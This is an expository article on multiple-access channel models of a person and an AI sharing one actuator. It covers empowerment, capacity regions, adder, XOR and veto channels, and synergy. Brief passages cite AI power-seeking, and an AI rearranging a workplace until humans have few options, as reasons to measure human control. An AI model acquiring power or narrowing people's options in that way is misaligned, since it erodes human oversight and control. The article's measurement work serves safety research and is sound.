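# Multiple-access channel models of humans and AI systems sharing actuators

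## What does it mean to treat a human's and an AI's actions as messages on one channel?

In information theory, a multiple-access channel is a model in which several senders transmit at once through a channel with a single output. Mobile phones sharing one base station are the usual example. The model also fits a person and an AI system acting on the same environment. Their actions are the messages, the resulting state of the environment is the output, and each party's influence is how many bits of information its action can put into that state. The model can be used to study whether increasing one party's influence must reduce the other's, and under what conditions both can increase.

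Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, have built a device of roughly this sort. A cap records the electrical activity of the wearer's brain, and software decodes from it how the wearer intends to move a computer cursor or robotic arm. An AI "co-pilot" with a camera infers the wearer's goal and helps steer the same cursor or arm. All four people who tried the device were significantly faster with the AI than without it, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). One, a man paralysed from the waist down, used the arm to move four blocks into place in about six and a half minutes, but could not finish the task without the AI.

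The faster finish doesn't show how much the man and the AI each controlled where the blocks went. The AI may have cleaned up a noisy signal and so given the man more control. Or it may have recognised the task and mostly done it itself, so that his signal made little difference. To tell these apart, one would have to know how the final position of the blocks varies with what he does and how it varies with what the AI does.

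### Bits, noise and capacity

Suppose a person acting alone has a controller with four buttons, each of which sends a cursor to a different corner of a screen. Call the button press A and the corner where the cursor ends up R.

The entropy of R measures how uncertain an observer is about the corner before looking. It is H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r), summed over the possible results. If all four corners are equally likely, H(R) is 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions needed to identify the corner. If the cursor goes to the top left corner half the time and to each of the others a sixth of the time, the entropy drops to about 1.79 bits, since the observer can guess better.

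Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty goes away once the observer knows which button the person pressed:

I(A;R) = H(R) − H(R|A)

Here H(R|A) is the uncertainty about the corner once the press is known. With reliable buttons there is none, so four equally likely presses carry the full 2 bits. Suppose a fault in the controller makes each press send the cursor to the intended corner half of the time and to the next corner clockwise otherwise. One bit of uncertainty then remains after every press, and the mutual information falls to 1 bit. A person could send the same 1 bit by pressing only the buttons for two opposite corners, because those two presses can never land on the same corner, so the four noisy buttons carry only as much information as two reliable ones. Milder noise also reduces the information by more than one might expect. If one press in ten goes to the wrong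 corner, with the other three equally likely, the mutual information falls from 2 bits to about 1.37.

Mutual information depends on how the person uses the buttons. Someone who only presses "top left" transmits nothing, however good the controller is. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input, so it depends only on the controller and the screen. If every action has one certain result, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. With noise there is usually no such shortcut, and people compute the capacity with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts with a probability distribution over the actions, shifts probability towards the actions whose results differ most from the average, and repeats until the probabilities stop changing.

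### Empowerment

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) used channel capacity to measure an agent's control over its surroundings. It defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its sensor readings some steps later. The researchers wanted a general guide to behaviour that a designer would not have to rewrite for each task. They were inspired by things that many creatures seek whatever their particular aims, such as money, status in a group of chimpanzees, and freedom to move in a board game. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has zero empowerment. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two results it can tell apart has 1 bit.

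The test cases were small grid worlds. On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put has log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of one-step empowerment. Over five steps it can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. An immovable box lowers the five-step figure to as low as 5.86 nearby, because it blocks some paths. If the agent can push the box and see where it goes, the figure rises to as much as 7.79, because the agent now controls the box's position as well as its own. If the agent can push the box but cannot see it, the figure is 5.93 everywhere, the same as without a box, because empowerment counts only effects that the agent can both cause and perceive.

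Empowerment also measures what an agent could do, which Klyubin and colleagues say generally differs from the change it actually makes. The calculation searches for the distribution of actions that would carry the most information, but uses that distribution only to compute a score. *AvE* (2020), a proposal for training AI assistants to raise a person's empowerment, notes that the distribution never generates behaviour directly. A passenger who could redirect a self-driving taxi but chooses not to therefore loses no empowerment. If the taxi would take the same route whatever she said, she has no influence over the route, even if it is the one she wanted. Whether more bits of empowerment also mean more of what a person wants is a separate dispute.

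Mutual information is symmetric, and it can be high between two variables even when neither affects the other. This matters a good deal when the other party is an AI that infers intentions. Suppose one block is left on the table, and both the man and the AI can see it. If the AI fetches it regardless of the brain signal, the man's intended movements will still match the arm's path, and mutual information computed from the recordings will be high even though he had no effect. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a review of the field, therefore defines the channel by intervention, which means setting the action to each of its possible values, independently of the circumstances, and observing what follows. Recordings of ordinary use are enough only when one can rule out a common cause, such as the block that both can see.

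### A second sender

When an AI system acts too, the result depends on both actions. The model describes the environment by the probabilities p(r|a,b), the chance of each resulting state r given the person's action a and the AI system's action b. For example, suppose a person and an AI system each push the same cursor left or right by the same amount. The cursor moves if they push in the same direction and stays where it is if they push in opposite directions.

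| Person's push (A) | AI's push (B) | Chance cursor moves left | Chance it stays | Chance it moves right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| left | right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| right | left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| right | right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The person's influence depends on how the AI behaves, even if the person and the cursor stay the same. If the AI always pushes left, the person chooses between "moves left" and "stays", so their capacity is 1 bit. If the AI instead tosses a fair coin each time to choose its direction, the cursor stays put half of the time whichever way the person pushes. Only the other half of the cases reveal the person's push, so their capacity is half a bit.

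That calculation treats the AI as part of the environment and the person as the only sender. It averages over the AI's behaviour, p(r|a) = Σ p(b) p(r|a,b), summed over b. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) computes a human's empowerment in the company of a robot this way. The method works well enough when the AI's policy is given, but it yields a single number for the person and leaves out the information the AI itself sends through the same cursor. If we treat both as senders, we keep the full p(r|a,b) and can work out which pairs of influence the two can have at the same time. Information theorists call the set of these pairs the capacity region.

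The two-sender version comes from a later Hertfordshire paper, *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012). It describes the information flowing from two sets of actuators as colliding in the next state of the environment, and it calls the environment a "choke point". An actuator is anything through which an agent changes the environment, such as a wheel, a motor or a software command. In the cursor example, two free choices between left and right can hold 2 bits in total. The cursor has only three possible results, which can hold at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so some of the information in the two choices is lost.

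Everything the person later sees on the screen, and everything the AI later picks up through its camera, comes through the state R. By a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, no later stage can contain more information about the actions than R did. So the limit at R also limits what either of them can perceive of their own effects.

Using a single R is a modelling choice. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) give each agent its own output and treat the other agents' actions as disturbance, which is known as an interference channel. They argue that this suits agents who each care only about their own future state. A common output seems more natural for two parties controlling one robotic arm.

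### What the basic model leaves out

Capdepuy and colleagues made four simplifications to get to p(r|a,b):

- Each agent acts once, and the analysis stops at the state that results. Over longer runs each could react to what it had seen, and the mathematics of feedback is a good deal heavier.
- The environment always starts in the same state, so the result depends on the two actions and nothing else. Otherwise one would have to track how much each agent knows about the current state, which complicates matters even for a single agent.
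- Both agents see the whole result. Real sensors deliver a degraded copy of it, so the figures are upper limits on what real agents could achieve.
- The agents act simultaneously, so neither can respond to the other's move. If their actions are correlated, the correlation must come from something both knew beforehand.

The model can include chance. In one example, two agents stand on a row of tiles and cannot occupy the same tile. If both head for the same empty tile, each gets it with probability one half. The model represents the agents' bodies and the rules of collision only through probabilities like this one.

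The second simplification leaves out the most. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010), the doctoral thesis behind the 2012 paper, distinguishes interference, where simultaneous actions disturb each other, from the effect of one agent leaving the environment in a state that later helps or hampers the other. With a fixed starting state and a single step, the basic model includes only interference. It doesn't cover an AI that gradually rearranges a workplace until its human colleagues have few options left.

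The channel model fits the Los Angeles device only loosely. The device's AI watched the decoded movements and helped as they unfolded over minutes, so the model describes, at best, an instant of the task. Capdepuy and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether their results would carry over to more complex situations.

### From grid worlds to AI safety

The Hertfordshire group came to this work from artificial life and robotics. Its multi-agent research began in 2007 with *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, by Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv. They simulated two agents on an eight-by-eight grid and varied how much the agents got in each other's way and how much each could sense of the other's position. When the agents could collide, their empowerment was higher the more they sensed of each other. The three researchers already called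 empowerment a "non-zero sum" utility, but they based this on simulations and did not use the channel model. Capdepuy made the link to the multiple-access channel three years later. A general algorithm for computing how much two independent senders can get through such a channel had existed only since 2004.

Writers on AI safety adopted the single-agent measure for different reasons. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give two. First, AI systems with very different objectives may all tend to acquire power, and nobody can recognise this without a way to measure power. Second, people may lose control through many small handovers, each unremarkable, so someone has to track how much control they retain. Capacity is also practical because one can compute it without knowing a person's goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, see this as an advantage because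 human goals change and may be impossible to identify, but they reject capacity as a measure of power because it has no clear connection to attaining goals.

Little research has combined the two strands. In 2026, Shah and colleagues still described empowerment among several interacting agents as largely unexplored, and the formal results on shared channels concern two generic agents, A and B. Capdepuy and colleagues note that their model applies equally well to one agent with two actuators. The results apply to a person A and an AI system B only as far as p(r|a,b) describes the pair. Any difference in speed or strength must be represented in those probabilities or in the actions available to each. Differences in skill are harder to represent. Capacity assumes a sender who knows the channel and can mix actions in the optimal proportions, and Heitzig and Potham object that it ignores the bounded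 rationality of real people. The capacity in bits is therefore an upper bound for the person, and quite possibly a loose one.

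## Which pairs of influence can the two have at the same time?

The person's capacity and the AI's capacity, each worked out separately, don't show whether the two can have both at once. On the shared cursor each can have 1 bit if the other always pushes the same way, but three possible results can't hold 2 bits. To find out which pairs fit, let R_A be the person's rate and R_B the AI's rate, in bits per action (R alone is still the resulting state). If the two choose their actions independently, three inequalities must hold:

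- R_A ≤ I(A;R|B)
- R_B ≤ I(B;R|A)
- R_A + R_B ≤ I(A,B;R)

The person's rate can't exceed what an observer who already knows the AI's action can learn from the result about the person's action. The same limit applies to the AI's rate, with the roles swapped. The sum of the two rates can't exceed what an observer can learn from the result about both actions together. Ahlswede presented this solution at a symposium in Soviet Armenia in 1971, and Liao reached it in a doctoral thesis at the University of Hawaii in 1972.

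Suppose the person and the AI each toss a fair coin to decide which way to push the cursor. An observer who knows the AI's push can work out the person's push from the cursor, so the first limit is 1 bit. By symmetry, the second is too. The two pushes determine the result, so the third limit, I(A,B;R), is the entropy of the result. The cursor moves left a quarter of the time, stays put half of the time and moves right a quarter of the time, which gives 1.5 bits. The pairs (1, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.75) therefore fit, but (1, 1) does not. On a graph with one rate on each axis, the pairs that fit form a pentagon, a square with its top right corner cut off.

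### Reaching a corner

Cutting the square leaves two new corners, at (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5). An observer can reach the first by decoding the person's pushes before the AI's. At that stage the AI's pushes are just noise, so the person gets I(A;R), which is half a bit, the same as when the person faces a coin-tossing AI that counts as part of the environment. Once the observer knows what the person did, they can subtract it from the cursor's movement. What remains is the AI's push with no noise on it, worth 1 bit. Decoding the AI first gives the other corner. The two steps always add up to the third limit, because

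I(A,B;R) = I(A;R) + I(B;R|A)

The subtraction only works if the observer knows the person's push even when the cursor stayed put, and a stationary cursor doesn't reveal it. So the person has to spread each message over many pushes, with enough redundancy for the observer to work out the ones the cursor didn't reveal. Half of the pushes are in effect erased, and Capdepuy and colleagues call the shared channel the binary erasure channel. It is more commonly called the adder, because its output is A + B if left is 0 and right is 1.

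### Four shared environments

How much of the square the two can reach depends on the environment. In the table, each party chooses 0 or 1, and the last three columns show the result in three environments.

| A | B | Two separate bits | Adder | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 0 |

With two separate bits, the person might decide whether a robotic arm turns left or right while the AI decides whether the arm's gripper opens or closes. The result shows both choices, so the sum limit is 2 bits, and the two can have any pair of influences from 0 to 1 bit each.

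XOR ("exclusive or") works like a staircase lamp with a switch at each end, one set by the person and the other by the AI. Someone who knows the position of one switch can work out the other from the lamp, so each party can have up to 1 bit. But the lamp is only on or off, so the sum is also at most 1 bit and the region shrinks to a triangle. If both parties set their switches by coin toss, no one can learn anything about either switch from the lamp alone. Noise shrinks the triangle further. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Examples of MACs. Maximal Pe and zero-error capacity* shows that if the result is wrong with probability δ, the sum is at most 1 − h(δ), where h(δ) is the entropy of an event with that probability. If the lamp shows the wrong state one time in ten, the two parties have about 0.53 bits to share.

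Real controls often allow pushes of any strength. Suppose the person pushes a lever with force A and the AI pushes it with force B, and the lever's position is R = A + B + noise, where the noise follows a bell curve. This is called the Gaussian channel, and a signal's power is the average of its square. If each party's power is at most 3 and the noise power is 1, each party's own limit is ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit, and the sum limit is ½ log₂(1 + 3 + 3) = ½ log₂ 7, or about 1.40 bits. An observer who decodes the person first must treat the AI's force as extra noise, which leaves the person ½ log₂(1 + 3/4), or about 0.40 bits. The corners are therefore (0.40, 1) and (1, 0.40). If the two took turns at the lever with the same power limits, they would get only 1 bit in total.

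| Environment | Person's limit | AI's limit | Limit on the sum | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | square |
| Adder | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | pentagon |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 1 | triangle |
| Gaussian, powers 3 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.40 | pentagon |

A look at the individual limits alone would not distinguish these four environments.

### Other policies, and taking turns

Each pair of policies sets three limits on the rates, and the capacity region includes every pair of rates that at least one pair of policies allows. For the adder, choosing both inputs by fair coin flips gives the whole region. Zhai proved in *On the Capacity Region of Multiple Access Adder Channel* that a single polyhedron also gives the whole region when there are more than two senders.

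In one example from MIT OpenCourseWare, one sender controls whether the other's signal gets through. A person and an AI would share a robotic arm this way if the person either let the arm move or held it still, and the AI picked left or right. If the person lets the arm move a fraction p of the time and the AI picks each direction equally often, the person's influence is limited to h(p), where h is the binary entropy function, and the AI's is limited to p.

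| How often the person lets the arm move | Person's limit | AI's limit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| half of the time | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| two thirds of the time | 0.92 | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| always | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each policy gives a rectangle, and together the rectangles make a region with a curved edge.

Taking turns adds the remaining pairs. If the two parties use one scheme for half the time and another for the rest, their rates are the averages of the two schemes' rates. On the staircase, the AI can leave its switch alone while the person uses theirs, and then they swap, which gives each of them half a bit. The region therefore contains every point on a straight line between two of its points. Filling in those lines gives what mathematicians call the convex hull. Both parties have to know whose turn it is, but they can fix the schedule before either has anything to send, so their messages stay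 independent.

### Computing the total

The total capacity is the largest I(A,B;R) that the two can achieve with independent policies. For the adder it is 1.5 bits. In a more complicated environment, finding it requires a search over those policies.

With one sender, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm does the job. Its score for how far the results of an action x differ from the average is

D(x) = Σ p(r|x) log₂ [p(r|x) / p(r)], summed over r

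In each round, the search multiplies the probability of each action by 2 to the power D(x), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel using a Parallelized Blahut-Arimoto* (2026) states that the search always converges to the true capacity, and that the number of rounds it needs grows at most in proportion to 1 divided by the acceptable error.

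Rezaeian and Grant extended the algorithm to several senders in 2004. With two senders, it updates the person's probabilities while holding the AI's fixed, scoring each of the person's actions by averaging over what the AI might do. It then does the same for the AI, and keeps alternating. Capdepuy used this version and described two precautions. If either party has more actions than there are possible results, one has to remove surplus actions, run the search on every reduced version and keep the best answer. A search that starts with all actions equally likely can also get stuck there, so it's safer to start with slightly uneven probabilities.

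The two-sender problem is harder because it isn't convex. A single sender can mix any two policies and get another allowed policy, and the mutual information then has no lesser peaks where a search could get stuck. Two independent senders can't mix pairs of policies this way. For example, they can both always push left or both always push right, but a half-and-half mixture of those pairs would make their pushes perfectly correlated, which independence rules out. In *On Capacity Computation for the Two-User Binary Multiple-Access Channel*, Bühler and Wunder (2009) gave an example, with two actions per sender and two results, where a search can go wrong. Three points pass the usual test for a maximum. One is the true maximum, with a total of about 0.46 bits, another is a lesser peak at about 0.42 bits, and the third is not a peak. They concluded that part of the theory behind the 2004 algorithm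 was incorrect.

At both peaks in that example, one sender always repeats the same action and the other does all the sending. So a designer who maximised the total influence of a person and an AI could leave one of them with none.

The algorithm may still find the right answer in practice. *Nonlocal and quantum advantages in network coding for multiple access channels* (2023) checked its results against an extensive search, and they agreed. But no method is likely to be fast for every large environment. In *Playing Games with Multiple Access Channels* (2019), Leditzky, Alhejji and colleagues built channels around a cooperative game. Each sender picks a question and an answer without consulting the other. If the answers win the game, the result shows both questions, and if they lose, the result is random. The senders can use the channel perfectly only if they have a strategy that always wins.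 For some games, finding out whether such a strategy exists amounts to solving 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. Deciding whether a pair of rates lies in the region is therefore NP-hard if the answer must be accurate to about 1/n³ for a channel with n results.

Dropping the independence requirement makes the problem convex and gives an upper bound on the total. Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels* that this bound can be arbitrarily loose. They also found an algorithm that computes the real total to a fixed precision in somewhat more than polynomial time, and efficiently when one sender has only two actions. The efficient case would include a person who can only approve or veto what an AI does, however many actions the AI has.

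### What the rates promise

In Ahlswede and Liao's theorem, each sender uses a code that turns each message on a list into a long sequence of actions. An observer who knows both codes and the probabilities p(r|a,b) watches the whole sequence of results and tries to work out both messages. A pair of rates belongs to the region if longer sequences can make the chance of a mistake as small as one likes. No code achieves this for a pair outside the region.

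A very short code, which *Improving Uniquely Decodable Codes in Binary Adder Channels* (2023) attributes to Lindström, shows how this works on the cursor. The person and the AI each push twice. The person chooses among three sequences of pushes, and the AI chooses between two. Each entry in the table gives the cursor's two movements.

| Person's two pushes | AI pushes left, left | AI pushes right, right |
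|---|---|---|
| left, right | left, stay | stay, right |
| right, left | stay, left | right, stay |
| right, right | stay, stay | right, right |

All six entries are different, so the observer always knows what both parties sent. Six possibilities over two pushes come to about 1.29 bits per push, of which the person has 0.79 and the AI 0.5. With a single push each, only one party can send anything without risk of error, so the total is 1 bit. Longer codes do better. *A Continuous Projection Converse and a Weighted Construction for Uniquely Decodable Code* (2026) gives one that reaches 1.3186 bits per push with sequences of 672 pushes, and proves that no error-free code can reach 1.4884. The full 1.5 bits is therefore achievable only if the observer accepts a small chance of error.

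When a person and an AI move a cursor only once, they can't spread a message over many uses of the channel, and normally neither is trying to send one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Multiple-access channel* gives an upper bound on the chance of error that applies even to a single use, but for the adder with two possible messages per party, the bound is greater than 1 and therefore uninformative.

The limits still hold when each party pushes only once, since one push each is the shortest possible code. The mutual informations still apply too. If both parties toss coins to choose their pushes, the cursor's movement removes, on average, 1.5 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about what they did, whether or not anyone meant to communicate. But the division of those 1.5 bits becomes doubtful. Whichever party the observer accounts for first gets half a bit and the other gets a full bit, and a single push gives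 no reason to prefer one order. Two senders can arrange an even split of 0.75 bits each with a code or by taking turns, but for one uncoded push that split is little more than a convention for dividing the total.

The region also assumes an observer who wants to recover both messages. Suppose someone watching the staircase lamp only wants to know whether the person's bit and the AI's bit match. They can tell from the lamp every time, even though each party is sending a full bit, which puts the pair at (1, 1), far outside the triangle. MIT OpenCourseWare shows that a suitable code keeps this advantage when the lamp is noisy. Shared control is often closer to this case, where the observer doesn't need to recover both messages. The paralysed man in Los Angeles needed the blocks to end up in the right place, and nobody had to work out from their positions what he and the AI had each done.

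## When must one side's influence fall as the other's rises?

With two separate bits, the person and the AI can each have 1 bit of influence at the same time. On the shared cursor they can't, although either could have 1 bit if the other stood aside. What differs is how far the limit on the sum falls short of the two individual limits added together. If the two choose their actions independently, the shortfall has a simple formula:

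I(A;R|B) + I(B;R|A) − I(A,B;R) = I(A;B|R)

The right-hand side is how much an observer who has seen the result would learn about one party's action by finding out the other's.

The proof is short. The total is I(A;R) + I(B;R|A), as before, so the left-hand side reduces to I(A;R|B) − I(A;R). The information that B and R together carry about A can be split in two ways:

I(A;B) + I(A;R|B) = I(A;R) + I(A;B|R)

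Independent actions carry no information about each other, so I(A;B) = 0 and the formula follows. MIT OpenCourseWare uses the same expansion to prove that the sum limit never exceeds the other two limits combined, and Capdepuy has an equivalent formula. Neither source applies it to a person and an AI. That application, the condition in the next part and the veto analysis after it are new derivations.

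Suppose the person and the AI each toss a coin to decide which way to push the shared cursor. Half of the time the cursor moves, which reveals both pushes. The rest of the time it stays put, which shows that the two pushed in opposite directions but not who pushed which way. Learning the person's push then reveals the AI's, which provides 1 bit of information. This happens in half of the cases, so the average is 0.5 bits, exactly the gap between 1 + 1 and 1.5. With the staircase lamp, learning one party's choice always reveals the other's, so the gap is 1 bit. With two separate bits, the result already shows both choices, so the gap is zero. For the lever that both push with varying force, the gap is about 0.60 bits, because the lever's position roughly gives the sum of the two forces, so for a given position, a harder push by one party implies a weaker push by the other.

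So the sum limit binds when the result leaves it ambiguous who did what. Noise that affects each party separately doesn't have this effect. Suppose the person turns the robotic arm, the AI works the gripper, and each mechanism independently does the wrong thing one time in ten. The observer is unsure about both choices, but learning one doesn't help determine the other. Each party's limit drops to 0.53 bits, and both can still reach that limit at once.

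### The condition for a forced trade-off

Let C_A be the most influence the person could have in a given environment if the AI behaved in whatever way suited the person best. Let C_B be the AI's maximum influence with the roles reversed. The environment forces a trade-off if the pair (C_A, C_B) lies outside the capacity region, because then the person and the AI cannot both reach their maximum influence at once.

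For an environment with finitely many actions and results, no trade-off is forced exactly when a single pair of independent action distributions achieves all of the following:

- I(A;R|B) = C_A
- I(B;R|A) = C_B
- I(A;B|R) = 0

If such a pair exists, the sum limit in the formula above equals C_A + C_B. The point (C_A, C_B) then satisfies all three limits, so it lies in the region.

The converse must also account for the parties taking turns between policies. Suppose the region contains (C_A, C_B). Every point in the region is an average of points that individual pairs of policies allow, and none of those points gives the person more than C_A or the AI more than C_B. An average can equal the maximum only if every point in it does, so some single pair of policies must allow (C_A, C_B). Under that pair, each party's individual limit is at its maximum and the sum limit is at least C_A + C_B, so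 I(A;B|R) must be zero. If an environment fails the condition, its region therefore excludes (C_A, C_B) even when the parties take turns.

The adder fails this condition. Each party reaches 1 bit of influence only by choosing its input with a fair coin toss, and when both do that, I(A;B|R) is 0.5. If the AI always pushes left instead, I(A;B|R) is zero and the person still has 1 bit of influence, but the AI has none. XOR fails in the same way.

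The condition concerns only the far corner of the region, so it doesn't show how much influence one side loses as the other gains. On the adder, the person can have a full bit while the AI has half a bit. Beyond that point, the person loses as much as the AI gains. On the staircase, if the person starts with the full bit, even the AI's first gain reduces the person's influence.

### A veto

Both of those trade-offs come from ambiguity. A trade-off can also exist when everyone can see exactly what the AI did.

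In this version of the earlier robotic arm example, the person steers and the AI can hold the arm still. If the AI blocks a command, a warning light comes on and the arm doesn't move, so there are three possible results: left, right and blocked. Ahlswede and Cai, in *Semi-noisy Deterministic Multiple Access Channels*, credit this channel to Vanroose under the name "Noiseless Binary Switching MAC".

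The warning light always reveals the AI's action, so an observer who has seen the result learns nothing more about that action from the person's command. Therefore I(A;B|R) = 0 whatever the two do, and the sum limit never binds. The individual limits are the earlier ones with the roles swapped. If the AI blocks a fraction β of commands and the person chooses left and right equally often, the person's limit is 1 − β and the AI's is h(β). The limits for the person and the AI are (1, 0) when the AI never blocks, (0.89, 0.5) when it blocks 11% of commands, (0.67, 0.92) when it blocks a third, and (0.5, 1) when it blocks half.

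The person reaches 1 bit only if the AI never blocks, and the AI reaches 1 bit only if it blocks half of the time. No AI policy can do both, because the person loses a chance to act each time the AI blocks. The environment therefore forces a trade-off even though there is never any doubt about what the AI did.

The amount the person loses for each bit the AI gains changes a lot along this curve. When the AI blocks one command in a hundred, the person loses 0.01 bits and the AI gains 0.08. Once the AI blocks a third of the commands, a small increase in blocking takes as much from the person as it gives the AI. Going from a third to a half, the person loses 0.17 bits and the AI gains only 0.08. Beyond a half, more blocking reduces both sides' influence.

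Because the result hides so little, the two can also reach this whole region with error-free codes, according to both MIT OpenCourseWare and Ahlswede and Cai. Error-free codes can't reach the whole region on the adder. They also fall short on another channel, due to Dueck and described by Ahlswede and Cai, even though its result reveals one sender's input.

A veto that leaves no trace is worse for both parties than a visible one. Suppose the person can choose "move" or "stay", and a blocked arm stays still. An observer who sees a stationary arm can't tell whether the person wanted it that way. If each party chooses by a fair coin flip, the result carries 0.81 bits in total, which is the figure *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) gives for this arrangement, usually called an AND gate. Each party's own limit is half a bit, so the two limits together exceed the total by about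 0.19 bits, which is I(A;B|R). Other policies can raise the total, but two possible results can't carry more than 1 bit, and the region is the same triangle as on the staircase. The visible veto has three possible results, counting the commands and the warning, so it allows a total of up to 1.58 bits.

The forced loss can also be very small. In another of MIT OpenCourseWare's examples, one sender has four actions and the other decides which two of them will produce the same result. Suppose the person has the four actions, the AI makes the decision, and the result shows what the AI decided. If the AI decides by tossing a coin, it has 1 bit of influence and the person can have 1.5. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the region as a rectangle with those sides, but this leaves out the case where the AI never changes its decision. The person then has three distinguishable results and can reach log₂ 3, or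 about 1.58 bits. The most the person can lose through the trade-off is therefore about 0.085 bits.

All of this assumes that the AI decides whether to block without seeing the command. A real safety filter usually reads the command first, so its action depends on the person's, and the formula for independent actions no longer applies.

### Synergy

Capdepuy's thesis approaches the same question through synergy, which is the information the two actions carry together beyond what each carries alone:

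Syn = I(A,B;R) − I(A;R) − I(B;R)

Neuroscientists have used this quantity to measure how much a group of neurons encodes about a stimulus beyond what the individual neurons encode. Synergy also equals I(A;B|R) − I(A;B). For independent actions the second term is zero, so synergy equals the shortfall in the sum limit.

One number measures both cooperation and conflict because it is the gap between the total and each of two baselines. The two parties' contributions add up to less than the total when each is measured by treating the other party as noise. They add up to more than the total, by the same amount, when each is measured as what an observer could learn while knowing the other party's action.

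| Environment | Sum when each counts the other as noise | Total, I(A,B;R) | Sum when the observer knows the other's action | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate bits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Adder | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gaussian, powers 3 and 3 | 0.81 | 1.40 | 2 | 0.60 |

Synergy can be negative when the actions are correlated. In the environment with two separate bits, if the AI copies the person's choice, each action still carries 1 bit, but it's the same bit, so the total is 1 bit and synergy is −1 bit. Capdepuy interprets this as redundancy.

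That reading has a long history, according to *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026). But *Hierarchical Quantification of Synergy in Channels* (2015) points out that a system can have synergy and redundancy at once, and the formula gives only the difference between them. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* argues that even two independent inputs can carry redundant information because of how the mechanism combines them, as in the AND gate. So zero synergy in Capdepuy's sense doesn't prove that the two actions never interact. This doesn't affect the sum limit, since the difference is what appears in the formula.

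### Capdepuy's three classes

Capdepuy used synergy and the benefit of coordination to sort shared environments into three classes. The benefit of coordination is the joint capacity minus the total capacity. The joint capacity is like the total capacity, but the two may correlate their actions.

In a non-interfering environment, each party controls its own independent aspect of the result. The thesis tests for this by checking that coordination adds nothing to capacity and that synergy is zero when all actions are equally likely. In a weakly interfering environment, coordination also adds nothing to capacity, but synergy is above zero. In a strongly interfering environment, the parties can reach the joint capacity only by coordinating.

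The later paper by Capdepuy and colleagues still compares capacities but replaces synergy with a test on rates. The test uses the pairs of rates that two agents can achieve when each knows only some shared information and not the other's action. The environment counts as interfering if coordination through that information makes new pairs achievable.

The table also includes another of their examples, which they call the totalistic channel. It works like a lever that two parties can each push left or right. The lever goes the way they push if they agree, and to a random side if they disagree. The last column gives the result of applying the condition for a forced trade-off.

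| Environment | Total capacity | Joint capacity | Synergy with coin tosses | Class by the tests | Forced trade-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate bits | 2 | 2 | 0 | non-interfering | no |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 1 | weakly interfering | yes |
| Adder | 1.5 | 1.58 | 0.5 | strongly interfering | yes |
| Totalistic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.12 | strongly interfering | yes |
| Visible veto | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 | non-interfering | yes |

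The classes agree with the condition on all four of Capdepuy's examples. They also agree whenever an environment splits into two independent channels, one for each party. Each party can then use its best policy without affecting the other, and the result never mixes up their actions.

A veto passes the tests for a non-interfering environment in both the thesis and the paper, but it doesn't fit their description of one. It passes the thesis's tests because it has no synergy and gains nothing from coordination. It passes the paper's test on rates because the curve already bulges outwards, so taking turns adds no new pairs. Yet in a non-interfering environment, as both works describe it, either party can reach any of its rates regardless of the other, which is false of a veto. The thesis's inference from zero synergy, that the two actions end up in independent aspects of the result, also fails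 here, because the arm has a direction only if the AI lets it move.

Capdepuy, who seems to have suspected this kind of gap, calls the classification "rough" in the thesis and leaves open whether synergy is a definite criterion for telling interfering environments apart.

The words "weakly" and "strongly" describe how much the two parties gain by coordinating, so they can also mislead a reader who wants to know how severe a conflict is. XOR is weakly interfering, but it has the harshest trade-off of the environments in the table, because every bit one party gets reduces what the other can get by one bit. The adder is strongly interfering, but it lets one party have a full bit while the other has half a bit.

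### Losses that nobody had to suffer

A forced trade-off is a property of the environment. Observing that one party's influence fell when the other's rose isn't enough to establish one, because the two may have been using the environment badly.

Suppose an AI with a veto goes from blocking 10% of commands to blocking 70%. The person's influence falls from 0.9 bits to 0.3, and the AI's rises from 0.47 to 0.88. The AI would also have 0.88 bits if it blocked 30% of commands, because h(0.3) = h(0.7), and the person would then have 0.7. Only 0.2 of the 0.6 bits the person lost were necessary for the AI's gain.

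A change in policy can also raise both sides' influence. If the AI goes from blocking 70% of commands to blocking half, the person gains 0.2 bits and the AI gains 0.12. The environment is the same for this change and the previous one, so looking at either alone could mislead someone about whether the two sides' interests coincide or conflict.

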